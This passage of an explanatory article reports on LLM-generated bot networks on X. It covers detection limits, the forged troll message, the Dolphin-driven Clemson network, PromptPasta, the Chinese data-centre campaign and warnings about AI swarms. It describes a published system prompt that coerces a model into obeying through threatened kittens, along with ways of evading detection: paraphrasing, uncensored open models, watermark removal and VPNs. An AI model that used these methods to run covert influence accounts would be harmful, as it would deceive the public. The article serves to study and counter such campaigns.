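An AUC of 0.989 would be a great improvement on the 2023 field test, but when bots are rare, most flagged accounts could still be human. A classifier with that AUC could catch 95% of bots while wrongly flagging 5% of humans. In the illustration with 100 bots among 10,000 accounts, it would flag 95 bots and 495 humans, a precision of about 16%. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically. They also warn that fox8-23 is old and that its bots were relatively easy to spot, so the same classifiers may do much worse on current bots. In their own data, text was harder to detect when it came from the larger of the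 two language models or was written with examples of the person's earlier replies.

Other recent work confirms that single posts are hard to classify. *When Detection Fails* (2025) measured how many machine-written posts detectors could catch while flagging only 1% of human posts. Binoculars, a detector that needs no training, caught about 1% of posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, no better than flagging posts at random. A detector trained for the task caught 58% to 84%.

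Asking a language model to judge accounts has not solved the problem either. La Gatta et al. (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models on three older bot datasets in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* and got F1 scores of 0.52 to 0.67. Those models were well behind the best available by then, so stronger ones might do better. People are no more reliable when they have only the text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites an accuracy of 50 to 52% for them, which is about chance.

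### The loss of the tools and the data

Nobody can now repeat Yang and Menczer's tests as they ran them, because OpenAI withdrew its classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

Botometer is now mostly an archive. The original version needed access to Twitter's API to fetch an account's current data and score it on the spot. OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API* announced a replacement in June 2024 that provides scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. Those scores can show how an account looked around the time of fox8, but not what it has done since. According to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, users can also get new scores if they supply the data themselves.

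That data has become much harder to get. In February 2023, when Twitter was planning to charge for its API, Michigan Public (2023) reported that the API let users download data in bulk and that the change could hamper large-scale research. *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access* (Golland, Watteler and colleagues, 2026) traces the platform's developer rules up to the present restrictions. The methods that look most promising for detecting LLM-run accounts also need the most data. Averaging requires many posts from each account, and coordination detection requires links, times and interactions from thousands of accounts at once. Yang and Menczer warned in their 2023 preprint that without free access it might become impossible to replicate their study or find new botnets of this kind.

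## AI-run networks on X since fox8

Yang and Menczer ended their 2023 study by forecasting how later bots would differ from fox8. They expected operators to stop publishing refusals by accident and bots to use AI-generated images. They thought operators might also switch to open-source models without safeguards, or train their own for malicious purposes. Fox8's software followed preset rules and used ChatGPT only to write, but Yang and Menczer thought later bots might become fully autonomous, with a language model also deciding what to read, how to act on it and which tools to use.

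Four cases from 2024 to 2026 put these forecasts to the test. In one of them, the leaked text was a fake.

### The forged "Russian troll" message

On 18 June 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll's software. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English, and a notice that the user's credits for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had run out. OpenAI investigated and concluded that its models could not have produced the message and that somebody had apparently written it by hand. Its code was not valid JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, and the model's name was wrong.

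Outsiders could have spotted both errors, but the errors alone would not have proved a hoax, because a badly written script can also garble its output. OpenAI also knew that, in the days before the hoax, the person behind the account had used its models to write short, combative replies to other X users, on subjects ranging from motorcycles to whether the Earth is flat. In the prompts, the user mostly told the model to be argumentative and showed no consistent ideology. OpenAI judged that the activity probably came from the United States and banned the user.

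People who took the message as proof that the account used AI were therefore right by luck, but probably wrong about the country. The original post got five reposts and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI published its findings on 1 October, more than three months later.

### Digital Yard Signs

In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University described a network with leaks that were much harder to fake. They counted at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, the first from 23 January 2024. The accounts posed as American conservatives and posted only replies to real users. They backed Donald Trump, attacked four Democratic Senate candidates and supported North Carolina's voter identification law. They also backed the losing candidates in two Republican primaries. Many other replies were about sport, probably as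 camouflage.

Linvill and Warren explain how they knew that a language model was writing for the network, though not how they first spotted the network. On 7 May, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". From June, the leaks pointed to another model, Dolphin, which its creator, Eric Hartford, had tuned to refuse far fewer requests. Dolphin frequently signed its posts and added notes to whoever had given it the task. A post about immigration was followed by a note that the tweet did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions".

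Some of the leaks mentioned kittens because of a system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every request, which Hartford had published to make Dolphin as obedient as possible. According to the prompt, the model and its mother would receive $2,000 each time it obeyed, and a kitten would die each time it refused. One account posted a refusal to write a tweet, then added that this response would save kittens. Such leaks are much better evidence than a stock apology, because anyone can compare them with the prompt on Hartford's blog and few people would think to imitate it.

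As Yang and Menczer predicted, operators turned to models with fewer safeguards, but the leaks continued. A filter for "as an AI language model" would have missed notes about hashtags or the character limit. These notes also revealed parts of the instructions directly, whereas researchers had to guess fox8's prompts from ChatGPT's refusals.

The leaked text did not reveal who ran the network. Linvill and Warren thought it was too large and too carefully designed to be the work of a lone enthusiast, and that its mix of candidates and issues did not resemble the work of a foreign state. They considered a domestic campaign possible, perhaps likely, but they inferred this from the choice of targets and had no payment or login records to support it.

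The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake. By mid-September their posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, about one repost or like for every 23 posts. Because replies appear under other people's posts, a typical one still got several dozen views. At 40 views each, 130,000 replies would add up to about five million views, though many people would be counted more than once. The accounts never answered anyone who replied to them, so they were less conversational than the fox8 bots.

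### PromptPasta

Leaked text contributed very little to exposing the next network. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration, such as the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. The title adapts "copypasta", internet slang for a block of text that people paste repeatedly. A language model apparently reworded each of the network's messages many times, which made the posts harder to match with software that looks for identical text. The sentiment and some adjectives stayed the same. For example, posts about Leavitt often called her both "honest" and "transparent".

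Alethea has a commercial reason to present these networks as a growing danger because it sells software that detects such campaigns. Its report ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. Readers could check many of the posts it discusses through links in the report, although X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation.

Alethea found at least one post that looked like a model's error message and tried to reproduce it with several models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the exact message in response to a prompt that might break its rules, though at other times it answered the same prompt normally. Alethea calls the match "not conclusive". It also asked Gemini where the message came from, and Gemini attributed it to a Google model. That answer is very weak evidence, because models can't reliably identify which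 systems use a particular phrase. The network's earliest posts, from shortly before the November 2024 election, also predate Gemini 2.5 Flash, so another model or a person must have written them.

The evidence of coordination was much stronger. Most of the accounts shared their creation dates with others in the network, and no major news event explained the clusters. Most profile pictures came from other people's accounts, stock photography sites and obscure memes, and a few accounts shared the same picture. The accounts posted mostly between 9 am and 6 pm Eastern time and very little at weekends, which would be odd for hundreds of independent political enthusiasts. None of this shows that a language model wrote the posts. The accounts usually replied 5 to 15 minutes after the original post and made mistakes such as using the hashtag #Trump2021, which suggests automation without human review.

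The accounts also contradicted each other. In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within a cluster of about 140 accounts, some then defended the decision while others attacked the administration they had been praising. Alethea attributes this to the model drawing on the general mood online instead of following a fixed script. A simpler possibility is that the prompts told the model to go along with whatever post it was answering, which would also explain why one account both praised and condemned the television presenter Rachel Maddow. Either way, the posts are stronger evidence of loose instructions than of autonomy, and the office hours suggest that staff or a timetable still controlled the accounts.

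### The data centre posts

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It wrote that 200 of them were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Axios noted in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) that X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres. X did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

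Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reported that the bots had probably made their images with ChatGPT. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described what seems to be the same campaign. It reported that a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, used OpenAI's models to write comments and draw cartoons that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted them with hashtags including #capacityauction, a reference to the auctions in which a grid operator secures future power supply. The hashtag also appears in X's screenshots, and TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) found that at least two of X's example images had been in OpenAI's report.

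OpenAI's models therefore generated at least some of the posts. Neither company has shown that the models generated posts for all 200 accounts, and X's announcement gives no reason to think that they did so for the other 199,800.

Darren Linvill, who co-wrote *Digital Yard Signs*, checked X's claim by searching for the hashtag on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). X had apparently suspended the accounts after two or three posts each, seven months before it announced anything. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that "no real humans" had seen the posts.

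That goes a little too far. His own earlier study showed that posts without likes or reposts can still have views, and a search for one hashtag might not find all 200 accounts. But OpenAI also found little or no engagement with most of the posts it identified. Opposition to data centres does not depend on them. According to Axios, 61% of Americans in an August survey opposed new data centres in their area.

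The published evidence on this campaign includes no leaked refusals, as Yang and Menczer had expected of later campaigns. Their forecast about images also came true. However, the campaign was still far from using autonomous bots, because people were typing the requests into ChatGPT.

### What AI companies and platforms can see

OpenAI could read the operators' prompts, so it did not have to wait for them to make a mistake in public. The operators wrote in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in English and used VPNs, services that hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. They also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. One report about Facebook discussed backup accounts and ways to keep the platform from noticing that accounts were working together. From this material, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology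 company with provincial government clients, which nobody could have learned from the 90 posts on X.

An AI company can also match its models' output to public posts. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* shows an example from an earlier OpenAI investigation, in which six X accounts each posted a comment from the same ChatGPT batch. To an outsider, the differently worded comments would look like the opinions of six strangers.

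OpenAI can see prompts only when operators use its own service. It linked a second group of X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, to another Chinese operation. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI relied on public signs such as creation dates and reposts, as any outside researcher would. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different models for different stages of their work. When they run an open model such as Dolphin on their own computers, no AI company sees the prompts.

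X can see who logs in, from which devices and internet addresses, and how many people view each post. It can link accounts that have nothing visible in common, but it cannot see the prompts. Outsiders have neither these records nor the prompts. They can't check the 200,000 figure because X named none of those accounts. Linvill could test the claim about the 200 only because Clemson had kept copies of deleted material. Such disclosures are also rare. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, calls this one X's first public takedown in years.

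Both companies have a financial interest in data centres, and OpenAI's report presents the campaign as an attack on a foundation of American technological leadership. The report's finding that the campaign had almost no effect is more credible because it weakens OpenAI's own account of the threat.

### The warning about AI swarms

In January 2026, the journal Science published a warning about much more capable networks by 22 researchers, including Menczer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

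- keep persistent identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

None of the four cases is known to meet this definition. PromptPasta varied its wording in pursuit of a shared goal, and the data centre operators worked on several platforms, but there is no sign that either used agents that remembered people or learned from their reactions.

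Schroeder and colleagues present the article's most serious claims as forecasts. A swarm could map a community, join it and test millions of small variations of a message to see which worked best. It could also post in many communities at once to make it seem that most people agree on something. People tend to adjust their opinions to those of their peers, so an apparent majority might persuade them where a single argument would not.

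The main reason for doubt is that earlier campaigns achieved little. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite a study of Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute such results partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI could remove. But the networks of 2024 to 2026 already had cheap, fast text and still lacked an audience. A swarm would also have to win real followers inside communities, and nobody has yet documented one doing so on X. That is only mildly reassuring, because researchers may again have found only the careless operators.

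### Proposed remedies

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to give independent researchers access to data, in a form that protects users' privacy, so that outsiders can check claims like X's. Platforms have little reason to agree, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest legal requirements, with penalties such as removal from app stores, but they acknowledge that a government could use such rules selectively to punish platforms it dislikes.

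Menczer has also called for watermarks, which are hidden signals that a model's owner builds into its output, for example by slightly changing how often certain words appear. Platforms could use these signals to recognise and label the text. But Yang and Menczer had already noted in 2023 that paraphrasing makes watermarks much harder to detect, and that users of open-source models can remove them. The operator of the Clemson network had moved to an open model within months.

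Another approach is to make fake engagement less profitable. Private sellers offer likes, followers and whole influence campaigns at low prices, and NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) assesses how well platforms block and remove what they sell. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms pay nothing for content that swarms spread, and ignore fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. Platforms would still have to detect the fake engagement first, which is the original problem. This would also work better against spammers than against governments and political campaigns, which don't need their posts to earn money.

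Finally, Yang and Menczer suggested that a platform might require an account to prove that its content is organic before showing it to a large audience. Deciding what counts as proof is difficult. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need to stay anonymous. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and charging a symbolic subscription fee to deter botnets. However, some accounts in the Clemson network already paid for X's premium subscription. A typical reply from the network also got only a few dozen views, so most of its posts would never have reached an audience large enough to require proof that they were organic.
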